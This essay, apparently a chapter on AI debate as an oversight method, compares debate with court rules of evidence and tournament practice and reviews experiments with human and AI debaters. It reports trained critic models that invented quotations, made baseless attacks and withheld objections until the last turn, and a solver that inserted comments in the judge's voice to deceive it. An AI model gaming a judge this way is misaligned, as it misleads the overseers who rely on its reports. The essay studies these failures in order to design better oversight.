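| A debater changes what a word means | The opponent questions a saved copy | Depositions, in part |
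| A debater keeps returning to one question | Extra rounds cost part of the score | Trial judges can exclude repetitive evidence; tournaments limit speaking time |
| A debater claims too much certainty | The score depends on the stated probability | None |

The rule about false impressions partly addresses critics' fear that true statements can mislead. It lets the honest debater argue directly that the facts do not support the conclusion, if it has the information its opponent left out.

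Barnes drew on this work in 2021 in her reply to Filan about people who judge AI debate by political debate. She also suggested further rules. Monitors could watch for suspicious tactics, developers could ban some kinds of rhetoric, and debaters could hold a separate debate about whether an argument was manipulative.

Her reply is a good reason not to dismiss AI debate just because elections are dismal. But it shows only that people haven't tried very hard. The OpenAI team did try, and fixed one problem after another until it met one it could not fix. Barnes did not expect strong assurance that any set of rules would be safe with powerful systems.

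### Rules of evidence

The 2020 online essay that proposed borrowing courts' rules of evidence drew on the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what evidence federal courts may hear. The essay argues that a trial resembles an AI debate because both have high stakes, a human decision-maker and firm limits on what each side can do. Parliamentary and election debates have fewer limits and aim less at truth.

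Under these rules, a court normally admits any relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. Most of the rules are exceptions to this. Rule 403, for example, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as misleading the jury, unfair prejudice or wasted time "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. Evidence that is only a little more misleading than useful is therefore still admitted.

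Other exceptions are more specific. Lawyers generally cannot use a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. The rules also restrict the use of statements made outside court as evidence, and limit the use of old convictions or religious beliefs to attack a witness's credibility. The essay suggested training AI debaters to avoid such arguments, or having a mediator remove the arguments before the judge sees them.

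A mediator might apply Rule 403 in a debate between two AI systems about whether a fever medicine is safe for children. The debater arguing that it is unsafe states, truthfully, "A four-year-old girl died the day after her first dose." The statement is relevant, because a dangerous medicine would make such a death more likely. But suppose two million children have taken the medicine, and about one child in a million dies on any given day from unrelated causes. About two children would then die the day after their first dose even if the medicine were harmless. A mediator could reasonably exclude the statement, because the girl's death proves almost nothing about the medicine but may sway the judge a great deal.

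If 40 children had died the day after their first dose, the mediator should let the judge hear about it. To tell the two situations apart, the mediator needs to know how many children took the medicine and how many would have died anyway. A trial judge can ask the lawyers to argue the point while the jury is out of the room. An AI mediator could likewise hear from the debaters without the judge present, but that would give them a reason to learn what persuades the mediator. The honest debater could instead give the judge the missing figures. Excluding the statement helps only if it would still sway the judge after the judge had heard those figures.

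The more specific exceptions fit AI debate less well. If a debater in self-play tells the judge that its opponent lied in earlier debates, the accusation applies equally to the debater, because both are versions of the same system. Courts restrict out-of-court statements largely because the opposing lawyer cannot cross-examine someone who isn't there. Applied strictly to AI debate, these restrictions could exclude quotations from documents, which are among the few things a judge can check. American courts generally allow a party to use its opponent's earlier statements, however, which is closer to what the OpenAI rules encourage.

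One commenter doubted that these rules had moved towards truth over their history. The author replied by pointing to the rules' stated purpose, the low bar for relevance and most of the exceptions. The author thought that other parts of the law mostly serve other goals. Time limits on bringing a case, for example, keep disputes from dragging on for ever. The author admitted that a few rules of evidence sacrifice truth, such as those protecting private conversations with a lawyer or spouse, but said that courts interpret them narrowly for that reason.

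This is a good answer about what the rules are for, but it doesn't settle the commenter's other worry, that rule-makers may misjudge which evidence misleads. Neither of them cited an experiment in which excluding evidence made juries' verdicts more accurate.

### Saving the best objection for last

Policy debate bans new arguments in rebuttals. In May 2026 a former policy debater proposed the same rule for AI debate, after seeing research in which an AI critic gained an unfair advantage by speaking last. In some of those debates, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply.

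Under the proposed rule, the judge would ignore an objection that first appeared in the final turn. The judge would therefore sometimes ignore a correct objection and reward a wrong solution. But repeated losses of this kind during training would encourage the critic to raise its objections earlier, when the other debater could answer them.

The rule would solve only part of the problem. According to *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, published in July 2026, the critic also gained from harsh, baseless attacks because its reward depended only on making the judge reject the solution. The critic could make these attacks in its first turn without breaking the rule. The update suggests penalising a critic when the other debater shows that its criticism is baseless, or having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. The researchers had tried neither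 and were unsure whether such fixes would lead to a sound set of rules or just "whack-a-mole".

Human debaters have also found ways around the ban, as the policy team did with its obscure sentence about the "death drive." An AI judge facing the same trick would have to decide whether a late explanation was a new argument or a clearer version of an old one. Saved copies of the debater could help, since the opponent could ask an earlier copy what the sentence meant.

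Africa and Elasky, the former debaters who replied to this proposal, both doubted that researchers should copy more of policy debate. The proposal had suggested training a separate AI agent for each speaker's role. Africa replied that extra roles would make debates less symmetrical. In the 2018 game both debaters do the same job, so whatever the system learns on one side also helps it on the other. With specialised roles, self-play might work less well, and researchers would find it harder to predict what training would produce. He thought any added role would need a strong justification.

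This counts against separate speakers more than against the ban itself, because the experiment that prompted the proposal already had unequal roles. Other experiments give conflicting results on how much self-play matters. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, which selects the best of several sampled responses, reports that improving both sides worked about as well as improving one side against a fixed critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. In their preliminary tests, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. Their results suggest that the two sides need to train together but need not do the same job.

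Elasky suggested other ways to stop a critic from holding back arguments. If the critic makes a bad objection at the end, the other debater could pay for another round to answer it, as in the OpenAI rules. In free-text debate, each side could have to state its full case at the start and add arguments later only in response to something new. Policy debate has a similar rule, and Elasky would train or instruct the judge to enforce this one. He also suggested simultaneous speeches, so that neither side could tailor its last statement to the other's. Both sides might still save their best arguments for the end, so he thought simultaneous speeches would work best combined with the requirement to state a full case early.

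Requiring each side to state everything at the start prevents surprise, but it also limits the questions that debate can settle. In 2020, a reader of *Debate update* suggested that debaters write out complete arguments first and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this was close to how she expected people to run debates in practice, but that it would work only for arguments short enough to write down.

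### Borrowed rules in recent experiments

Much recent work that draws on law borrows from areas other than trial procedure. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, proposes designing AI systems to obey suitable laws, interpret their instructions as lawyers interpret statutes, and owe their users duties like those an agent owes a client. It mentions rules of evidence as an example of law that can change, but does not propose using them in AI debates.

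*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) resembles a courtroom more closely. AI agents play the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney and other roles. Each side can challenge the other's evidence, and argument follows in a separate stage. But the aim is to simulate a trial, not to train a debater to be honest.

In theoretical work, "cross-examination" has come to mean something very different from the courtroom practice. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a game about the likely output of a computer program that involves chance. One debater claims that the program outputs 1 at least two-thirds of the time. At each step, that debater states the probability of the next part of the calculation. The cross-examiner, who never has to ask a question, either accepts the figure or stops the game and disputes it. The judge then needs to examine only the disputed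 step.

Experiments on AI debate use some rules that resemble those of tournaments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, two language models argue about who committed the crime in a detective story. They first present facts without comment, then argue from them, and finally give rebuttals that may reinterpret the evidence but not add to it. A debater can therefore make a new argument at the end, but only from facts already presented. The experiment does not test the effect of this rule.

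The closest thing to a comparison of debates with and without a tournament rule concerns speech length. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words. They were not trying to imitate a tournament, and they described the unlimited debates only as preliminary experiments.

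The critic had a limit of 150 words, so it could not fit in more by speaking faster, as a student with a time limit can. But it turned to bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated. The limit also left too little room to explain some subtle mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an extra turn in which the model defending the solution could answer the critic. The defender then spoke first and last, as the affirmative does in policy debate. They found no benefit in preliminary experiments with their usual judge. When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fewer than 50 words, the extra turn made the judge's decisions more reliable and the solutions more accurate. However, the defender often used the turn to write in capitals and accuse the critic, so the rule improved the results without improving the debaters'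 arguments.

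## Controlled experiments with human and AI debaters

Courts and tournaments rarely find out whether a verdict was right, but experimenters can choose questions whose answers they know and count how often the honest debater wins. OpenAI's early debates and physics puzzles were small and informal, but since 2022 other researchers have run hundreds of debates between people and far more between AI systems. Debate helped the judge in some of these experiments and made no difference in others.

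### Stories that the judge cannot read

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote arguments for a correct answer and for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole passage saw both arguments, but these did not help them choose. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

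*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used the same collection a year later and had more success. Michael and colleagues picked questions about science-fiction stories that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge never saw the story. Two debaters who had read it defended randomly assigned answers, one correct and one incorrect. Each turn could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were not invented. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop.

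Nineteen people took part, each as both debater and judge. Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest debaters they could find, and at least 15 participants had tournament experience. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were researchers, three of whom had also debated competitively, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. In some sessions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, replaced the human debaters or consultant.

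| | Sessions | Judge chose correctly | Average rounds | New text quoted per round (limit 500 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Every debate had exactly one honest side, so 84% is also how often the honest debater won. Spencer had to estimate the equivalent figure for juries with a statistical model. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, and Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap as large as the one between the human conditions would arise by chance about one time in 25. There was no clear difference between the two GPT-4 conditions.

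The judges also stated probabilities, and here their results were less impressive. A judge who gave the correct answer probability *p* and asked for *t* extra rounds scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who says 50% at the outset scores −1, and one who gives the correct answer 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the outset. Extra rounds and overconfidence both lowered their scores. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

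#### Quotations and an opponent to choose them

Judges could rely on genuine quotations, but these cannot explain the whole gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy. Human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than two human debaters combined. By the end, judges had seen an average of 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates, yet they were wrong more often in consultancies.

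A dishonest consultant can leave out the passages that would ruin their case. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. This somewhat eases the worry that debaters will mislead with true statements, though it depends on both debaters having read the same story. GPT-4 used quotations less effectively than people did. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had already appeared earlier in the debate, compared with 3% in debates between people.

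Judges got only about two dozen human debates wrong, so the breakdown of their mistakes is rough. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could reply. In 21%, the honest debater had not responded to the opponent, which tournament judges also punish. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in 8%, or about two debates, which is fewer than critics of competitive debate might expect from competitive debaters. But Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have failed to find better lies.

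Participants met regularly to discuss rounds that had gone wrong, and developed tactics. If the judge asked a dishonest consultant for evidence for the other side, the consultant could reply that the story contained none. The consultant could also seem especially cooperative once the judge became suspicious. Judges learned to ask for more text around particular quotations, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. Liars tended to take longer to write, so the software waited until both speeches were ready before showing either to the judge.

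Michael and colleagues didn't adopt the 2018 rule that one exposed flaw should lose the debate, because honest people sometimes misread a story. Judges still tended to vote against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This occasionally led them to the wrong answer, for example when the dishonest debater persuaded them that the honest debater had lied. In at least one debate, the honest debater did lie, thinking it would help.

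Long arguments with a hidden mistake had stalled the OpenAI work but were not a serious problem here. Debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story, which the physics debaters could not do.

Michael and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial litigation. They thought that two copies of one model could avoid the inequalities between opposing lawyers. They saw little hope in an AI version of the inquisitorial system, because developers would first have to train a neutral investigator to seek the truth. The researchers had turned to debate because nobody knew how to do that.

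### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which language models debated stories that the judge could not read. Some judges were people and others were weaker models, and debate again did better than consultancy. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate (see *Confirmation bias*), but their accuracy rose when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness. If persuasive skill helped liars and honest debaters equally, accuracy should have stayed about the same. This increase is therefore some of the best evidence that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least when the truth is in a document that both debaters can quote.

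Debate looks weaker when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In another 2024 study, led by Kenton, weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe debate's gains over consultancy in that study as smaller than those on hidden stories. They add that the benefit on reading questions also shrinks if the judge can see the passage, and suggest that some of it came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate it. Without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

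This may also explain the failures of 2022. Judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues could look at the whole passage for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. Michael and colleagues suggested that the early debates also failed because they ended after at most one refutation and the judge could not ask questions. No one has changed these features one at a time with human judges. In later tests with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found no clear benefit from letting the judge ask questions, and almost none from rebuttals. That makes the judges' access to the passage a more likely explanation, although the AI judges were checking code, not reading stories.

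The feasibility claim is about juries that hear rival experts. Hiding a story from the judge imitates that situation poorly, because anyone who could read the story could answer the question. A juror listening to two pathologists can see the same photographs they do and still not know what the marks mean. Tasks that hide nothing from the judge are closer to this, and the evidence from them is more mixed.

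### One debater has to defend a false answer

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues lets debaters choose their sides, but in their experiments they assigned sides, as trials and tournaments do, and most later researchers did the same. The resulting figures come from a kind of contest that the proposed training method would often avoid.

Assigned sides also make consultancy look worse. The dishonest human consultants in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. Overall they were right in 74%, and about half the consultants were honest, which implies that judges were right in about 88% of the honest sessions. Suppose the consultant argues for a false answer in a share *q* of all sessions and nothing else changes. The judge's accuracy is then

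0.88(1 − *q*) + 0.60*q* = 0.88 − 0.28*q*.

At *q* = ½ this gives the 74% in the table. It reaches 84%, the figure for debate, when *q* is about one in seven. If the consultant lied less often than that, the judge would have done at least as well without an opposing debater. The calculation is crude, since a judge who expected fewer lies would probably trust the consultant more and miss more of the remaining ones. But it shows how much the comparison depends on *q*, which the experimenters chose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accordingly specifies this number when reporting the usual result, that judges do worse under consultancy when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

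The harsh case is worth testing because nobody knows how often a powerful AI system would argue for false answers, and one trained to win a judge's approval would have the most reason to do so when the judge couldn't tell. An adviser that is usually honest might still be dishonest on the questions that matter. A gain over consultancy is evidence that an opponent protects the judge from a determined liar. It doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary AI assistant, and comparing debate with a judge who answers alone gives better evidence on that question.

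Assigning sides may also make lying look less effective than it is. When GPT-4 acted as consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and it argued badly for false claims. Judges who caught it in a clumsy lie could infer the right answer, but they could still doubt an honest case. Irving and Askell had worried that human scientists would also argue badly for false claims.

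Some researchers have tried letting the speakers choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Letting both debaters choose is harder, because two copies of one model often choose the same answer and have nothing to argue about. Many recent experiments instead have one model propose a solution and another criticise it.

### Judges who start out wrong

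Judges had no prior opinions about the science-fiction stories, but they often do about real disputes. Jurors, for example, may arrive with beliefs about the police or medicine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which some of the human judges held mainstream views and others sceptical ones. Reading a debate between AI systems made their judgements 6.9 percentage points more accurate, while consultancy made them 1.3 points less accurate. The researchers also gave AI judges the demographic profiles and beliefs of particular kinds of people. After debates, those AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

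*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger test on less familiar subjects. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited 507 people online and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a statement about American policy towards them. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

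The share of correct judgements rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but the researchers had made the starting point artificially low. With roughly 100 people in each condition, 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. With consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The honest side had an advantage in these debates, but a much smaller one than in the New York experiment, where debaters could prove what the text said.

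Carro and colleagues expected that models trained to be truthful might converge on the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to argue consistently from a general stance, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

#### Voting and deliberation

Most debate experiments use a single judge, but Carro and colleagues also tested discussion and voting, as in a jury. When they combined individual judgements by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers formed these voting groups during analysis by pooling judgements that people had already made.

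In another condition, two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% of the time after it, so talking did not improve their accuracy, at least in groups this small and conversations this short.

Discussion did more harm among some AI judges. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of one model and told each copy to hold either a true or a false general belief. A judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The diversity of juries may therefore be more worth copying than their discussion.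 Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the jury theorem gives little reason to expect much from a panel of them.

#### Why the AI judges did worse

The effect of debate on single AI judges varied by model, even when the researchers assigned the judges no beliefs. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, although chance might explain the fall, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model.

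All but the smallest of the AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly without a debate. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy has little room to improve, and a clever false argument could lower its accuracy considerably. Although the AI judges were generally weaker than the debaters, they had knowledge about the questions that the human judges lacked. The human results are therefore more relevant to the feasibility claim, and the AI results to developers who plan to use models as judges.

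### Critics who may agree

Elasky and colleagues removed the assigned sides. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy read it and chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution without a critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer could mark.

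Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance by macro-F1 instead of simple accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones, each of which counts both false alarms and misses. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves every one without checking is right 75% of the time. That judge would score about 0.86 on correct solutions and zero on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43.

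| Task | Stronger model / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
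| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, although the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In those three, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. Consultants in this experiment could choose what to defend, so the gains do not come from forcing them to lie.

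The last column suggests why the other two pairings failed. When a critic claims that a program breaks on a particular input, a good judge works through that input to check. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once a critic had spoken, and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. In both failed pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so accepting its criticism would not have helped. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate works when the critic has information the judge lacks and the judge checks the critic's claims.

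If that is right, it narrows the feasibility claim. Jurors can compare a witness's story with a timetable, but they cannot rerun a laboratory test, and they have little choice but to treat much expert evidence as testimony. Debate would help them most when an expert can reduce the dispute to something jurors can check, as the honest debater did with quantum probabilities at OpenAI.

Five pairings are too few to be sure of the explanation. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a set of mathematics problems, instead emphasises that the judge has to be above some threshold of capability. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that such a threshold might exist. The three successful pairings were also the most capable overall, so the data fit both explanations. Elasky has since criticised his own earlier experiments from 2026, in which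 two debaters each proposed a solution. He said that the format gave them little reason to engage with each other and that one set of problems was broken.

### Debaters trained to win

Nearly all the debaters so far were people, or models that had been instructed but not trained to debate. The 2018 proposal is about training, and a model that has practised against a judge thousands of times may behave quite differently. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about long texts, assigning them the false side half the time. AI judges were more accurate when judging the trained debaters. Training consultants to persuade did not improve judges' accuracy. These results agree with the finding on persuasive debaters, and extend it from debaters whose arguments were selected to debaters that learned to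 argue through training.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether such training also improves the answers. They trained a model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the solutions eventually got worse. The model had learned to insert comments in the judge's voice, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

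Kenton and colleagues also revisited the 2018 question of whether anyone has to lie, in a new form. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, then rewarded it for convincing the judge. At first it obeyed, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. During training it abandoned the instruction and solved the problems correctly, which the researchers thought was an easier way to win. The critic doesn't fully explain this change, since a solver without one also went back to correct answers before it learned to deceive the judge.

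Critics became less honest. One set of instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but it gained only when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it almost never conceded. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Nobody had told the critic to defend a false position, but its reward tied it to one side as firmly as a prosecutor's job does. The solver could choose a true answer, while the critic gained nothing by agreeing with one, which probably explains why only the solver became more honest.

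In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An honest debater therefore needs to be persuasive as well as correct. Part of the difficulty may be that the judge is stubborn or inconsistent.

#### The last turn

The experiment that prompted proposals to copy tournament rules came from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. In a project there in winter 2026, Lennie Wells and Joan Velja had one model solve mathematics problems and a copy of it criticise the solutions, with a much smaller model as judge. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones as the critic learned to agree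 in its first speech and attack in its second.

Many of the critics' late attacks were baseless, so *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, the former policy debater's post, is too generous in describing critics as withholding "the most valuable critique until the final turn". Kenton and colleagues, summarising the project, also attribute the critic's success to spurious objections. The critic often got a correct solution rejected, so the honest side lost, whereas saving a sound objection for the end would only have prevented a fair reply.

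This trick could not have appeared in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues. The critic spoke last there too, but it spoke only once, so it had no earlier turn in which to feign agreement. The critic also had a strict word limit, and the MATS debates differed in other ways, including easier problems that the solver had nearly mastered before training began. The comparison therefore cannot show which difference mattered most. The MATS result also rests on a single set of training runs.

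Tournament debaters nevertheless know the trick of holding arguments back for the last speech. In the discussion of the post, Elasky called it a problem in human debate and said its appearance in training was fairly predictable. The training result supports the warning claim more strongly than any former debater's memories, because the researchers could watch the habit develop and count the correct solutions that lost.

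Experiments with untrained debaters are limited in what they can reveal. In the three successful pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues, adding rebuttals to the opening statements left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The critics had never been rewarded for winning, so they had no reason to save arguments for later. Elasky now thinks his next experiments should focus on the failures that self-play produces.

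## Whether human precedents can predict debates between much stronger AI systems

AI debate is meant for systems that may argue far better than any lawyer or tournament champion. We can use human precedents to predict how such systems will debate only if debates between much stronger speakers work the same way as debates between moderately skilled ones.

In 2022 Eli Tyre wrote an online essay on this question, summarising a conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Tyre thought AI debate depended on the assumption that as debaters get better at arguing, the winning strategy comes ever closer to making valid arguments for true conclusions. If that is false, debate adds no guarantee of safety. Tyre looked for existing contests in which a similar assumption holds or fails, and settled on public discourse and efficient markets.

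### Short falsehoods and long truths

Tyre argued that simple, attractive falsehoods often beat complicated truths in public discourse. His example was the argument that because many people work hard for very little, the law should guarantee everyone fair pay. He thought this argument failed, though he allowed that more sophisticated arguments for a minimum wage might succeed. He would have to explain why it failed by setting out the principles of supply and demand and showing that they apply to wages, which might take a slim textbook. The pattern he describes is familiar, but his example is a poor one because economists disagree about minimum wages.

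A longer explanation also gives an opponent more to attack, because it has more steps and one weak step can undermine the whole argument. If the honest debater needs the longer explanation at every stage, the liar has a systematic advantage.

As a possible reply, Tyre suggested that AI debate, unlike public discourse, keeps narrowing to the most contested point. Irving and colleagues had described how this narrowing could shorten a long argument. A debater states what the first half establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. Ten such choices reduce a 1,000-step argument to a single step.

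Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. Bob asks how many are below 500,000, and she correctly answers 41,538. She is now committed to 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob disputes that half and asks her to divide it again. After about 20 divisions they are arguing about one number, and the judge can check whether it is prime without having to count the primes.

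A dishonest debater who attacks the textbook also has to pick one point to dispute. If every step is sound, the honest debater can defend a thousand steps almost as easily as three. The judge may not need to understand the subject. In one example from the 2018 paper, the debaters agree that a mathematical object is "the left adjoint of a forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never seen these terms can still conclude that the object must be unique. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and wanted experiments to test whether people can make such checks reliably.

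Tyre's second comparison is harder to answer. In an efficient market, competition pushes the price of a good down to the cost of producing one more. Tyre imagined buyers who expect three times as much enjoyment from a lollipop as they will get. If a lollipop costs 20 pence to make, and buyers expect 30 pence worth of enjoyment but get 10, the market will sell it to them for 20 pence and they will lose 10 pence on each one. Competition between debaters may likewise produce the most convincing arguments possible, but if the judge is biased, the most convincing argument may be false.

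Even when a debate narrows the dispute, a liar can steer it towards whichever point the judge is most likely to get wrong. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The honest debater's case might depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects.

However, the market comparison leaves out the opposing debater. A seller gains nothing by telling customers that lollipops will disappoint them, whereas a debater can win by showing the judge that a convincing argument is wrong. Tyre replied that this requires the judge never to find a false argument more convincing than the correct reply to it. He accepted that exceptions might be too rare to matter, but what he knew of human psychology made him doubt it.

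### How hard the speakers search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, had made a related objection in January 2021, in the discussion under Ngo's essay. Ngo was somewhat encouraged by the theory that human reasoning developed largely through people trying to persuade each other. Yudkowsky replied that a new kind of argument is useless for persuasion until it can sway listeners, so the ability to recognise good arguments must have developed first, for some other reason. He added that if arguments had served only to win people over, there would be no reason for them to help anyone build a spaceship. Ngo agreed with that last point and clarified that, in the theory, listeners were also trying to tell better arguments from worse ones.

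Yudkowsky thought this history also implied a limit on how much persuasion human judgement can withstand. People developed their judgement while listening to other people, so it should roughly withstand human persuasion. He imagined an AI system that produces sentences for a person to rate from 1 to 100. Training it to get high ratings amounts to searching for sentences that this person rates highly, and human judgement is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search".

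He illustrated the problem with some statistics. Suppose the rating *U* of a sentence is its true quality *V* plus an error *D*, and that *V* and *D* are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. The average true quality of sentences with a rating of *u* is then

*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*)),

where the variance, var, measures how widely a quantity is spread. If *V* and *D* both have a variance of 1, a sentence rated 3 has an expected quality of 3 × ½ = 1.5. If the variance of the error is ten times larger, a sentence rated 11 has an expected quality of 11 × 1/11 = 1, and the other 10 points are error.

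In both cases a higher rating still means a better sentence on average, as Yudkowsky pointed out, so these figures alone don't show that searching harder does harm. His pessimism also depended on the possibility that ratings are much less reliable for some kinds of sentence than for others. Suppose both variances are 1 for 999 sentences in 1,000, but the error for the remaining one has a variance of 100, perhaps because that sentence exploits some quirk of the listener.

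| Rating | Chance that the sentence is of the unreliable kind | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

A search that stops at a rating of 5 finds better sentences than one that stops at 3, but a search that reaches 8 finds almost only unreliable ones. Early web search engines, which ranked pages by how often they contained the search term, had a similar problem. According to Yudkowsky, this method worked well for finding omelet recipes until spammers began filling their pages with the word "omelet". Stock phrases in tournament debating are a milder example of the same problem.

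If human advocates search only as far as the first two rows, their record can show that more persuasive arguments tend to be better, but not what happens in the third row. The 2024 finding that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive has the same limitation. Barnes and colleagues wrote of their own work at OpenAI that even if they found rules that withstood the most devious human debaters, they might still be unsure whether those rules would withstand superhuman ones.

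Failures of human debate are somewhat better evidence than its successes about how debates between stronger AI systems would go. If human liars can already fool a judge, stronger AI liars probably can too, but a stronger honest debater might also expose a lie that a human opponent missed.

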